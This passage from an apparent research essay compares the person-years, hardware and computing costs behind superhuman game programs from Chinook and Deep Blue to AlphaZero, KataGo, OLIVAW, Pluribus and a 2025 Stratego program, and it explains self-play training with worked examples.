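Rosenbloom took most of these methods from earlier work on chess and other games. One of them, *iterative deepening*, searches one ply, then two, then three, and uses each result to order the moves for the next search. Published methods are a large part of why a beginner could build a leading program in five months, and Samuel had far fewer of them to borrow.

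Faster hardware made little difference among IAGO's rivals. The programs that finished second to seventh in the 1981 tournament all ran on microcomputers, while IAGO ran on a large university machine. At the 1980 event, the two worst programs searched 7 to 8 plies deep but evaluated positions poorly, while the better ones searched only 4 or 5 plies.

Buro's tests of Logistello point the same way, since a better search method gained him far more than a faster computer did.

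Hardware mattered more in checkers. The IBM 7094 that played Nealey in the rematch could do 250,000 additions a second. Chinook's 1994 computer had sixteen processors running at 150 million cycles a second. If each processor did one addition per cycle, the newer machine was about 9,600 times as fast. Chinook needed roughly three times as much computing for each extra ply, so the added speed would allow it to search about eight plies deeper.

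According to a description from the time of the rematch, Samuel's program looked at least six moves ahead, and as many as twenty in difficult positions. Chinook searched at least 21 plies on average in 1994. If "moves" meant plies, the two minimum depths differ by 15. The faster machine explains about eight of those plies, and better search methods and longer thinking time would have to account for the other seven or so. This split is rough, because the two programs measured depth differently and Chinook's processors were sometimes idle. Still, it's hard to attribute nearly all of the difference to either hardware or software.

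With a computer fast enough to search eight plies deeper, Samuel's program would probably have improved far more than Chinook did from faster hardware between 1992 and 1994. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that extra plies bring diminishing returns in checkers, although chess studies had suggested that each one adds about the same amount of strength. This makes sense because a deeper search helps only when it changes the move, and a program that already looks 19 plies ahead has found most of the tactics. A six-ply search leaves many more to find.

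Samuel's program would have had trouble with Tinsley without endgame databases like Chinook's, which Samuel could not have built. Even the six-piece tables take about 540 megabytes at five positions to a byte, and computing the larger ones occupied around a hundred workstations. This part of Chinook needed cheap computing, which no amount of extra programming could have replaced.

### The hours anyone put in

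IAGO and Logistello each had one main programmer, but IAGO took about 0.4 person-years and Logistello roughly 3.75, about nine times as much. Rosenbloom's shorter project left IAGO with no opening book. IAGO also evaluated each edge of the board separately, so it could badly misjudge a corner where two edges meet, and this led it to misjudge two of Cerf's moves in the championship match. Rosenbloom listed several repairs he might try. Buro spent years on the same kinds of problem, and his corner patterns and learning opening book dealt with many of them.

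Hours alone were not enough on a 1960s computer, when most of the search methods had yet to be invented. Samuel may well have spent more time on checkers than Buro spent on Othello, but his program still lost all eight of its games against Hellman and Oldbury in 1966. In Scrabble, one person-year of work on a home computer may have been enough to build a superhuman program, and the main thing missing before 1986 was someone trying to build one.

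In checkers, hardly anybody tried for a long time. Newspapers treated the 1962 win as a computer defeating a master. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. By the late 1970s, popular magazines were claiming that computers had become unbeatable at the game. According to the University of Alberta page, which collects several such claims, researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years.

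Computer scientists had little prestige to gain from working on checkers because their colleagues thought Samuel had already solved it. Funding was also harder to get, since the people who judged grant applications had often heard the same thing. In 1991 NSERC, the Canadian research council, turned down Schaeffer's request for funding to work on checkers. When he asked an official about it the following year, the man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" In a later talk, Schaeffer said the field had neglected checkers "because of a single human oversight", presumably Nealey's.

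Schaeffer has a personal stake in this account, since he lost the grant. Chess had more prestige and would have drawn most researchers even without the myth that checkers had been solved, which Samuel himself never claimed. The myth didn't stop the Duke team, and NSERC did eventually support Chinook. The myth is better seen as something that made an already unfashionable game harder to work on.

### Many years, little work

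*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, estimates that checkers programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 1956, or by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |

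All of these dates are uncertain. The checkers figures come mostly from Wikipedia, where the researchers found several contradictions. Their starting date rests partly on a rise in IBM's share price after the company showed Samuel's program to shareholders in 1956. They admit this is weak evidence that the program played at beginner level. The end date is Tinsley's withdrawal after six draws.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its 1957 rating from a chart that gives no sources. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above beginner level by about 1950. The end date for the crossing is the year a program's rating on a Swedish computer list first exceeded the highest human rating, though the two ratings come from different pools of players. Counting from 1957 to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov instead would give 40 years.

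The early Go data are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses for that period, including some by the developer of a successful Go program.

The 38 years in checkers include time when nobody was working on the problem, so they are a poor measure of how hard it was. A rough count of the labour gives a different impression.

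| Work on checkers | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel, mid-1950s to about 1970 | A quarter to half of his time | 4 to 7.5 |
| Duke program | Three people, from a third of their time for one year to two-thirds for two | 1 to 4 |
| Chinook, 1989 to August 1994 | As estimated earlier, with and without the wider team | 8 to 12.5 |
| Colossus and other programs | A guess | 1 to 4 |
| Total | | 14 to 28 |

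The total effort on checkers, spread evenly over 38 years, comes to between a third and three-quarters of one person working at any time. About half of that effort went into Chinook, in roughly the last five of those years. In the nearly two decades between the end of Samuel's work and the start of Chinook's, people may have spent as little as two person-years on checkers.

The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, especially for Samuel, who left no count of his hours that would settle it. Even 56 person-years would average only one and a half people. In Scrabble, by contrast, Sheppard began writing programs in 1983 and, if his own account is right, Maven passed the champions about three years later.

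A team of four could not have finished checkers by 1961, even if it had packed the same twenty or so person-years into five calendar years. It would have had no way to compute or store the large databases, and it would have lacked the search methods that chess programmers developed while checkers research stalled. The person-year count leaves out all of that chess research, including the ten years Schaeffer spent on chess programs before he started on Chinook.

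## How do the costs compare with those of chess, backgammon and Go?

Chinook took roughly ten person-years, and Logistello and Maven about four each. By comparison, Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built the backgammon program TD-Gammon largely alone in the early 1990s. The chess program Deep Blue began as a student project and grew into a corporate project with a team and custom chips. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely from self-play.

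### Seven programs side by side

The table marks each figure as documented (D), estimated (E) or unknown (U). The person-year estimates multiply the number of people by an assumed share of their time. Machine prices are in 2025 dollars, converted using the yearly average of the US consumer price index, which multiplies 1994 prices by about 2.2, 1997 prices by about 2.0 and 2015 prices by about 1.4.

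| Program | People | Elapsed years | Person-years | Match machine | Computation in training or preparation | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | 4 main members, about 9 in all (D) | 5 (D) | 8–12.5 (E) | $1.1 million (D) | Under 100 machine-years for the largest tables (E) | Canadian grants and the University of Alberta; Silicon Graphics lent the machine (D) |
| Logistello | 1 (D) | 6–7 (D) | 3–6 (E) | $6,000 (E) | 5–10 machine-years (E) | University of Paderborn, then NEC (E) |
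| Maven | 1 (D) | Up to 12 (D) | 3–7 (E) | $5,000 (E) | One day for the first evaluation function (D); the rest (U) | Sheppard, then Hasbro (D) |
| TD-Gammon | 1 (D) | About 3 (E) | 1–3 (E) | $33,000 (E) | 1.5 million games (D), or 1–3 machine-months (E) | IBM (D) |
| Deep Blue | 5 named at IBM, plus grandmasters (D) | 12 (D) | 25–35 (E) | $4 million (E) | U | Carnegie Mellon University, then IBM (E) |
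| AlphaGo | 20 authors (D) | About 2 (E) | 15–30 (E) | $1.4 million (E) | 1,450 processor-days for the final networks (D) | Google (D) |
| AlphaZero | 13 authors (D) | 1–2 (E) | 5–15 on top of AlphaGo (E) | U | 5,000 chips for 9 hours in chess and 13 days in Go (D) | Google (D) |

The price estimates assume that Logistello's PC cost $3,000 when new, Maven's $2,500 and TD-Gammon's workstation $15,000. AlphaZero played on four of Google's own chips, which have no market price because the company did not sell them.

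Adjusting a past price with the consumer price index shows how much purchasing power the buyer gave up. The same computing power would cost far less today.

### TD-Gammon: one researcher and a workstation

TD-Gammon judged positions with a small neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights. It trained by playing against itself, adjusting the weights after each move to bring its earlier predictions closer to its newest one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of a new prediction. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a network with no knowledge beyond the rules reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Adding features he had designed for an earlier program, Neurogammon, made the network much stronger.

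According to the web page *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 of the program trained on 1.5 million games. Tech Monitor reported that it ran on an RS/6000, an IBM workstation. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, with about 20 legal choices for each roll of the dice, so the training took around 1.65 billion evaluations. At an assumed 500 evaluations a second, that would take 38 days. This estimate leaves out the time spent adjusting the weights and the extra length of the early games, which were much longer because the untrained program moved at random.

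TD-Gammon's match results don't show whether it was superhuman. Its average loss to top players fell from about 0.25 points a game in 1991 to 0.18 in 1992. In a later 40-game session, it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. In 1998 it lost a 100-game series against the world champion by eight points. If the result of one game typically varies by three points either way, the total over 100 games varies by 30, so an eight-point loss is almost no evidence of who was better.

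Expert opinion was more favourable. Robertie thought the program would be the favourite against any human in a long session, because it never got tired or careless. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, considered its positional judgement far better than his own, though he found it weaker in some technical positions. The program had probably matched the best humans by the mid-1990s, but the evidence that it had surpassed them is weaker than for Logistello.

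Reproducing the result took even less work. Boyan (1992) reimplemented Tesauro's method and confirmed his results as part of a summer thesis project. Even a full-time summer is only about a quarter of a person-year, although Boyan already knew that the method worked.

### Deep Blue: thirty processors and 480 chips

Feng-hsiung Hsu began the Deep Blue project in 1985 under the name ChipTest, according to the web page *Deep Blue (Chess Computer)*. IBM hired him and Murray Campbell in 1989. IBM's *Deep Blue* also lists Joe Hoane, Jerry Brody and C. J. Tan among the computer scientists who worked on it. No published count of their hours is available, but a rough estimate is 30 person-years: five for the student period, seven and a half each for Hsu and Campbell, six for Hoane, and four for everyone else.

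Much of this work went into hardware. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, writes that IBM spent three years designing the chess chip for the first Kasparov match in 1996. He then substantially revised it for the rematch. The 1997 machine had 30 RS/6000 processors, each controlling up to 16 chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of its theoretical maximum. More software work could have made it two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on its chess knowledge instead.

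The Deep Blue machine cost about $2 million in 1997, assuming $50,000 for each processor and $1,000 for each chip with its share of a circuit board. Thirty person-years of work at an assumed $100,000 each would add $3 million. The total of $5 million is about $10 million in 2025 dollars. People also quote much larger totals without a breakdown, so it is unclear whether those include publicity, general research or computers that IBM could use again.

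### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: large teams, short projects

DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors. If they spent half their time on the program for two years, the project took 20 person-years. DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks for about three weeks on 50 graphics processors to predict the moves of strong human players. It then spent a day improving that network through self-play and a week training another to estimate who was winning. The training took about 29 days on 50 processors, or about 1,450 processor-days.

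At an assumed dollar an hour, this would cost only about $35,000. But that figure covers just the final training runs, and the team must have made many others to find out what worked.

AlphaGo used a bigger machine to play. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. At $300 per ordinary processor and $4,000 per graphics processor, they would have cost about $1.1 million. The table gives this machine's price because the version that beat Lee ran on Google's own chips.

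The smaller version, which ran on a single computer with 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games against rival programs but lost 77 per cent of its games against the large version. So the extra hardware helped against the best opponents, but most of the lead over earlier Go programs came from the method.

AlphaZero's paper has 13 authors, nine of whom had also worked on AlphaGo. The program used 5,000 Google chips to produce its training games. Nine hours of chess training took 45,000 chip-hours, and 13 days of Go training took 1.56 million. At a dollar per chip-hour, again an assumption, the chess training would cost $45,000 and the Go training $1.6 million. Estimates of "the cost of AlphaZero" can therefore differ by a factor of 35 depending on which game they cover. Published estimates usually also multiply chip-hours by a rental price. They can be too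 high because that price includes the owner's profit, or too low because they tend to leave out failed experiments.

The seven programs differ far more in computation than in labour. Hsu estimates that processing one chess position would take up to 40,000 instructions on an ordinary computer. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move, which is equivalent to up to 1.6 quadrillion instructions. TD-Gammon's whole training took about 50 trillion operations, if each evaluation took 30,000. On these figures, Deep Blue did up to about 30 times as much work on a single move as TD-Gammon did in all its training. Deep Blue's team put in perhaps 15 times as many person-years as Tesauro did on TD-Gammon.

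### Were chess and Go simply harder?

The number of legal moves is a poor guide to cost. Chinook, which plays checkers, cost more than TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon, or Maven, which plays Scrabble, although checkers has the fewest moves of the three games. Tesauro gives typical figures of 8 to 10 legal moves for checkers and 30 to 40 for chess. In backgammon, a player can roll 21 different combinations and has about 20 legal moves with each, so every ply multiplies the possibilities by about 420. Scrabble offers even more plays in an average position.

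A deep search takes much more computation in chess than in checkers because chess has more legal moves at each turn. With nine legal moves per turn in checkers and 35 in chess, a 12-ply alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering visits about a million final positions in checkers and 3.7 billion in chess, about 3,500 times as many.

Backgammon and Scrabble programs could avoid deep search because they played very well with an evaluation function that took little compute. In backgammon, a program that scores positions with a simple weighted sum of the pieces on each part of the board plays better than a typical human beginner, and TD-Gammon learned such a sum within a few thousand games.

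Tesauro also explains why dice make learning easier. They lead the program into varied positions without any special effort, and they help even randomly played games finish. The chance of winning also tends to change gradually between similar positions, whereas in chess, moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss.

For these reasons, he expected his method to have more trouble with chess and Go. Early results supported this. When researchers adapted it directly to Go on a 9-by-9 board, instead of the full 19-by-19, the program needed 659,000 training games before it could narrowly beat a weak public-domain opponent.

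AlphaZero gives the best comparison of difficulty, because the same team used the same method and the same number of training steps for each game. Training took 35 times as long for Go as for chess, partly because Go games are longer and the board is larger. The gap is smaller if we count only the time needed to overtake an existing program. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. It took 30 hours, seven or eight times as long, to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, although the two opponents were not equally far above the best humans.

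The difficulty of Go explains much of what AlphaGo cost. Small teams had worked on Go for decades without coming close to the top professionals, and AlphaGo depended on large neural networks that had only recently become practical. In 1999 Hsu thought Go might be well beyond computers in the near future, and it took another 17 years for a program to beat a top professional. Difficulty explains less of Deep Blue's cost, since small teams beat chess champions with much cheaper machines a few years later.

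### What IBM paid to win in 1997

Hsu's tests suggest that Deep Blue's hardware made a fairly small difference at the very top level of play. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version, ran several chips on a single workstation, at most about a thirtieth of the full machine's hardware. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. A score of three to one implies a lead of about 190 rating points, and Hsu estimates that Deep Blue Jr. was rated above 2700, which would have placed it among the world's ten best players.

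Kasparov was rated around 2815. Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win over him corresponds to a performance rating of about 2875, though Hsu says six games are too few to take that number seriously. On these figures, at least 29 more processors and their chips added somewhere between 100 and 175 rating points.

Even one chip was much stronger than commercial programs. In early 1997, a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed slowed a chip to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed. That made it about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro, yet it won all ten games against two leading PC programs. Over 40 games, some with Deep Blue Jr., the chess chips scored 95 per cent. Hsu warns that the score exaggerates their strength, because they kept exploiting the same weaknesses in the commercial programs' positional judgement.

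So the PC programs of 1997 lacked chess knowledge as well as speed. Both improved over the following years. Hsu expected a newer chip to search 30 million positions a second and thought it might let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. He planned to build one through a start-up company, but no such match took place that year.

Programs on ordinary processors matched the champions soon afterwards. Deep Fritz, written by Frans Morsch and Mathias Feist for a chess software company, drew 4–4 with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Early the next year, Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky's Deep Junior drew 3–3 with Kasparov. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 on a PC with two dual-core processors.

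One of those two wins came after Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move, so the score overstates the program's advantage. He would probably have drawn that game otherwise, and Deep Fritz would have won the match 3.5–2.5, the same score as Deep Blue.

Deep Fritz examined about eight million positions a second in 2006. Judging by the speed of Hsu's slowed chip, the best commercial program of 1997 examined roughly 140,000 to 350,000. PCs and their programs had therefore become 23 to 57 times as fast, but Deep Fritz was still only a twenty-fifth as fast as Deep Blue. Better move selection and chess knowledge had to make up the difference, unless Kramnik was a much easier opponent than Kasparov.

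Waiting would have saved nearly all of the estimated $4 million that Deep Blue's hardware cost. A PC like the one used in 2006 might have cost $5,000, or $8,000 in 2025 dollars. Waiting would also have saved the work of designing and connecting chips. If that was half the labour, worth another $3 million, then about $7 million of Deep Blue's $10 million was spent on getting the result sooner.

| What counts as catching up | Years after Deep Blue's win | Cost per year gained |
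|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz draws with Kramnik, 2002 | 5.5 | $1.3 million |
| Deep Fritz beats Kramnik, 2006 | 9.5 | $0.7 million |

These figures are very rough, but only a large error would change the conclusion that most of the money went toward getting the result sooner. The remaining $3 million or so paid for work that any champion-level chess program would have needed in some form. The later programmers also worked for years, but their person-years are not documented.

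A rich sponsor alone does not make a project expensive. IBM paid for both Deep Blue and TD-Gammon in the same decade, at the same research centre. Deep Blue was meant to beat the best human chess player. Tesauro says he developed TD-Gammon to explore learning methods rather than to build the strongest backgammon player, so he had no reason to buy extra hardware for a particular match.

The Chinook team also finished sooner by borrowing computers and hurrying work on its databases. It had less choice about waiting, since a cheaper program finished in 2000 would have come five years after Tinsley's death.

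### Stronger opponents and more competitors

A larger pool of players usually produces a stronger champion. If skill followed a bell curve, the best of a thousand players would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Chess and Go have had far more serious players than tournament checkers, Othello or Scrabble, which explains part of the difficulty Deep Blue and AlphaGo faced.

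But a small community can produce a player who is extremely hard to beat, as checkers did with Tinsley, and most of Chinook's effort went into preparing for him. Similarly, Deep Blue Jr. was already good enough to compete with most of the top ten chess players, and IBM needed most of its hardware to get from that level to Kasparov's.

Hsu also emphasises that strong humans adapt. In 1984 the chess master David Levy played a four-game match against Cray Blitz, then a leading program of about his own strength. He found its typical weaknesses and won 4–0. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but by then Kasparov had worked out its weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily. For the rematch, Hsu's team made the weights of the evaluation function adjustable by software and changed some between games. Preparing for such a match therefore took engineering that raising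 the program's average rating would not have required.

Fast chess was easier for computers. A program first beat a grandmaster at five-minute chess in 1977, but none did so at normal speed until 1988. Hsu also describes a match in which a PC program beat the world number two, Viswanathan Anand, 4.5–1.5 in fast games but lost 1.5–0.5 in slower ones. His article dates the match to 1988, apparently a misprint for 1998. Superhuman play at five-minute chess would have come earlier than Deep Blue and cost much less.

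The strength of the opponents does not explain all of the difference in cost between Deep Blue and the smaller projects. Deep Fritz also faced a world champion from the same large pool of players, in 2006, but its machine was cheaper because it came later. Chess was no easier by then, and its champion was still a strong player. In Go, it is harder to separate the strength of the professionals from the difficulty of the game.

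The number of competing programmers matters too. Schaeffer recalls that by the late 1980s his rivals in computer chess had more money, people, time and computers than he had. IBM was about to hire the team that had overtaken everyone else. He felt he could not compete, and then his colleagues asked him about checkers. The small projects may look cheap partly because their authors chose games that no large company was trying to win. A professor who stayed in chess would have appeared in the table only if his program had beaten Kasparov before Deep Blue did.

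### Failed projects and inherited research

All seven programs in the table reached the top of their game or came very close, so the table leaves out failed projects. If four similar attempts fail for every one that succeeds, the average cost of a success is five times what the winner spent. Nobody has counted the failures in these games well enough to know the true ratio.

Chinook's person-years leave out Schaeffer's earlier work on chess programs. He learned the craft partly by translating a successful one, RIBBIT, into another programming language after its author gave him a copy. He spent a year adding chess knowledge to a program called PLANNER, but the result disappointed him. PRODIGY, which he wrote with a fellow student, lost every game at the 1981 North American computer championship and finished last. His next program, PHOENIX, had much less knowledge but examined far more positions,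 and it repeatedly beat PRODIGY.

Other programmers also built on earlier work. Hsu writes that the basic method in Deep Blue's move generator came from Belle, a chess machine built at Bell Laboratories. He calls all modern chess machines and programs clones, in some way, of the 1970s program Chess 4.5. TD-Gammon used Richard Sutton's learning method, a 1970s formula for deciding when to double the stakes, and features from Tesauro's own earlier program, Neurogammon.

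Many of these builders also knew each other's work. According to dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 134*, a 2002 issue of the journal included papers on Deep Blue and on Othello, backgammon and Scrabble programs by the people who wrote them, with an introduction co-written by Schaeffer. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, wrote his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer taught.

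AlphaGo also relied on human play, since its first network learned from about 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. If each game took half an hour of each player's time, the games took 160,000 hours in total, or 80 person-years, several times the estimated labour of the AlphaGo team. The players played for enjoyment and DeepMind did not have to pay for their time, but a team working on a game without such a record would have needed another source of training data. AlphaZero later learned without human games, but it used far more computation and its team had already learned how to build AlphaGo.

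## Can small teams still do it, and at what cost?

Small teams still build superhuman game programs, and the computing can be cheap. In 2025 six researchers at four American universities beat the most successful Stratego player in history with a program they trained for less than $8,000. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues estimate in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, which had not surpassed the best humans, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

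In Go, by contrast, DeepMind found the method, and much smaller teams then repeated the result for a fraction of the price. Finding a method and repeating a result have very different costs, so it helps to look at them separately.

### Repeating a known result

Quackle, a free Scrabble program by Jason Katz-Brown and John O'Laughlin, is an early example. Like Maven, it assigns values to the letters a player keeps and simulates the candidate moves. In 2006 it beat David Boys, a former world champion, 3–2, though the match was too short to show who was stronger. Its programmers had the advantage of already knowing from Maven that the approach worked.

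The computing power needed fell much more visibly in Go. Facebook copied DeepMind's self-play method in ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 V100 graphics processors for about 13 and a half days. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how Wu then built a stronger program, KataGo, using an average of about 27 of the same processors over 19 days. Wu is the paper's only author and lists the trading firm Jane Street as his affiliation.

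- ELF OpenGo: 2,000 × 13.5 × 24 = 648,000 processor-hours
- KataGo: 27 × 19 × 24 ≈ 12,300 processor-hours

At an assumed dollar per GPU-hour, training KataGo cost about $12,300, compared with $648,000 for ELF. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both examined the same number of positions per move, and slightly more when both had the same thinking time. Wu did not test KataGo against human champions, so the claim that it was superhuman depends on ELF having been superhuman.

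Part of KataGo's saving came from varying the length of its searches. A program that learns from self-play has to learn which moves are good and who is winning. Longer searches give it better information about moves, but each game yields only one result, so learning who is winning takes many games, and long searches make each game slow. KataGo therefore searched 1,000 positions on a random quarter of its turns and only 200 on the others, after starting with smaller numbers, and it learned only from the turns with the long search. The average is 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 400 positions per turn, so the same computing produces two and a half times as many games as searching 1,000 positions on every turn.

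Wu also had the network predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If the program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the map of ownership shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't. He measured the value of each change by training without it for about two days and seeing how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Change left out | Extra training time needed |
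|---|---|
| Mix of long and short searches | 37% |
| Forced tries of unlikely moves, removed again before learning | 25% |
| Letting every part of the network see the whole board | 60% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 30% |
| Predicting ownership and score | 65% |
| Hand-made Go features and shortcuts | 55% |

Together, these changes make training about nine times as fast. The first four, which would work in many games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the last two, which depend on Go, account for a factor of 2.6. That leaves a factor of five or six out of the total of fifty. Wu suspects that some of the changes matter more in longer runs, and attributes part of the rest to differences in programming and equipment.

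Techniques that work for one game don't automatically work for another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training chess programs with limited computing power, calls the Go program KataGo the closest practical precedent but warns that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

KataGo's later networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100-days to train, about 29 times as much as the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That paper chose KataGo as its target because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. As the title says, other programs could still be trained to beat such a player, so the extra training had not removed all its weaknesses.

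### A training run on free computers

The cheapest run with a good record of its cost was in Othello. *OLIVAW* (Norelli and Panconesi, 2021) describes how the pair, who worked at Sapienza University in Rome, trained a program of that name on Colaboratory, a free Google service, using nothing of their own but a laptop. Nineteen other people lent their Google accounts to generate games, some of them from smartphones, much as computer owners had once lent the Chinook team their idle machines.

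OLIVAW follows the design of AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. The training works as follows:

1. **Start with a random network.** Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). At first both are meaningless.
2. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores a few hundred possible continuations. The network's probabilities decide where it looks first, and the values of the positions it reaches show which moves lead somewhere good.
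3. **Play a game.** The program plays both sides. It chooses the first 20 moves partly at random, so that the games differ, and then always takes the move it searched most.
4. **Store the lessons.** For every position, it records how it divided its search among the moves, and who won in the end.
5. **Update the network.** Training adjusts the weights so that the network predicts both records better.
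6. **Test the new network.** The new version plays 40 games against the old one. If it wins clearly more often, it takes over and produces the next games. If not, training continues.

Step 2 has to balance two aims, since the program should concentrate on good moves but also notice when a neglected move is better than it looked. In KataGo's version of the rule, which Wu spells out, each new exploration goes to the move with the highest

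priority = *V* + 1.1 × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*)

*V* is the average value found so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. After 100 explorations, an invented position might look like this:

| Move | *V* | *P* | *N* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.37 |

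The search tries C next, even though C has the lowest value so far, because it has hardly explored C. If C still seems poor, its priority falls and the search returns to the others.

In step 5, the training minimises an error with two main parts:

error = (result − *v*)² − Σ *s* × ln *p*

Here *v* is the network's value for the position, *s* is the share of the search that a move received, and *p* is the network's probability for that move. A third, small term keeps the weights from growing too large. In the example, the shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the network's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the network's value was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.64 + 0.82 = 1.46. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the value to 0.5, would cut the error to 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89.

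The network's predictions now reflect some of the search's results. The next search therefore starts from better predictions and produces better results, and the network then trains on those. Repeating this cycle lets the program improve without any human games.

Norelli and Panconesi got more training examples from each game by having their program also learn from positions that its search had examined closely but that were never played. For these positions, the program used the search's estimate in place of a final result. This doubled the number of examples, which mattered because generating games took more computation than any other step.

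The run lasted 30 days and went through 20 versions of the network, with about 2,500 games for each. One game took 6 to 30 seconds, depending on how many positions the program searched per move.

| Versions | Positions searched per move | Games | Seconds per game (assumed) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 100 | 10,000 | 6 | 17 |
| 5–11 | 200 | 17,500 | 12 | 58 |
| 12–20 | 400 | 22,500 | 30 | 188 |
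| Total | | 50,000 | | 263 |

Twenty updates of an hour and a half each add 30 hours, and the test games add up to 20 more. The total is about 310 machine-hours, which would cost around $310 at a dollar an hour, or more if several challengers failed their tests. Logistello's first 60,000 self-play games took 10,000 to 20,000 hours.

The result was weaker than Logistello's, though. In late 2018, OLIVAW lost a close series to Alessandro Di Mattei, the 2019 Italian champion. It failed to convert winning positions near the end of games because it had cut most training games short once one side seemed certain to lose. After Norelli and Panconesi had it play every training game to the end, a later version beat Di Mattei 4–0. In January 2019, OLIVAW lost 2–1 to Michele Borassi, a former world champion then ranked in the top 50. Norelli and Panconesi say that OLIVAW was not yet superhuman.

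OLIVAW was limited to 1,000 positions per move against Borassi, while Logistello could examine 160,000 a second. With 10,000 positions per move, OLIVAW lost only 5.5–4.5 to a setting of the Othello program Edax that strong players consider at least equal to the best humans. Letting OLIVAW search more positions might have made it superhuman, but nobody tested that against a champion.

The low price also depended on other people's experiments. Norelli and Panconesi did a single training run and took many of its settings from published studies, because testing alternatives would have cost too much. They knew from AlphaGo Zero that the method worked, and from Logistello that a computer could beat the best Othello players.

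### Finding a new method

Poker required different methods from Go because players can't see each other's cards. University groups were the first to succeed. The paper *DeepStack* (2017), whose ten authors include several from the University of Alberta, describes an expert-level program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It also reports that Libratus, which Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional specialists in January 2017. Sandholm and Brown followed it in 2019 with Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables.

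The poker program Pluribus needed far less computing than the earlier Libratus. Libratus took millions of core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processing unit working for an hour). Training Pluribus took eight days on a single 64-core server, or about $144 at the cheapest cloud prices. Both programs needed additional computing during play, but a student could now pay for a superhuman poker program.

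The poker methods worked partly because poker has little hidden information. A Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands. Sokota and colleagues explain that these methods need more computation as the number of possibilities grows. In Stratego, where players try to capture each other's flag, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways.

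DeepMind tried first with DeepNash, which trained for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of Google's own chips. The paper on it has 34 authors. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had ranked in the all-time top three on Gravon, which it called the largest Stratego website. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had already left the site and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. They are rivals, but DeepNash's later results support their objection. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, with losses to most of the top-ranked players who played it.

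The new program, Ataraxos, has three main parts. The first is a pair of networks that learn by self-play to arrange and move the pieces. The second is a network that learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. It is easy to train because the pieces' identities are known in self-play. The third is a search that runs during a game. It draws many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move under all of them, and shifts the program's choice towards the moves that did well. Maven had done something similar with plausible racks of tiles.

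The difficult part was keeping the self-play stable. With hidden information, a good strategy has to be unpredictable, and two copies of a program can get stuck in a cycle in which one learns to bluff, the other learns to call the bluff, the first stops bluffing, and so on. Ataraxos makes large changes early in training, while a strong penalty keeps its play varied, and then gradually reduces both. Play became predictable and easy to exploit if the penalty shrank too fast, and the program stayed weak if it shrank too slowly.

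The main training took 16 H100 processors for a week, and the guessing network took four of them for four days:

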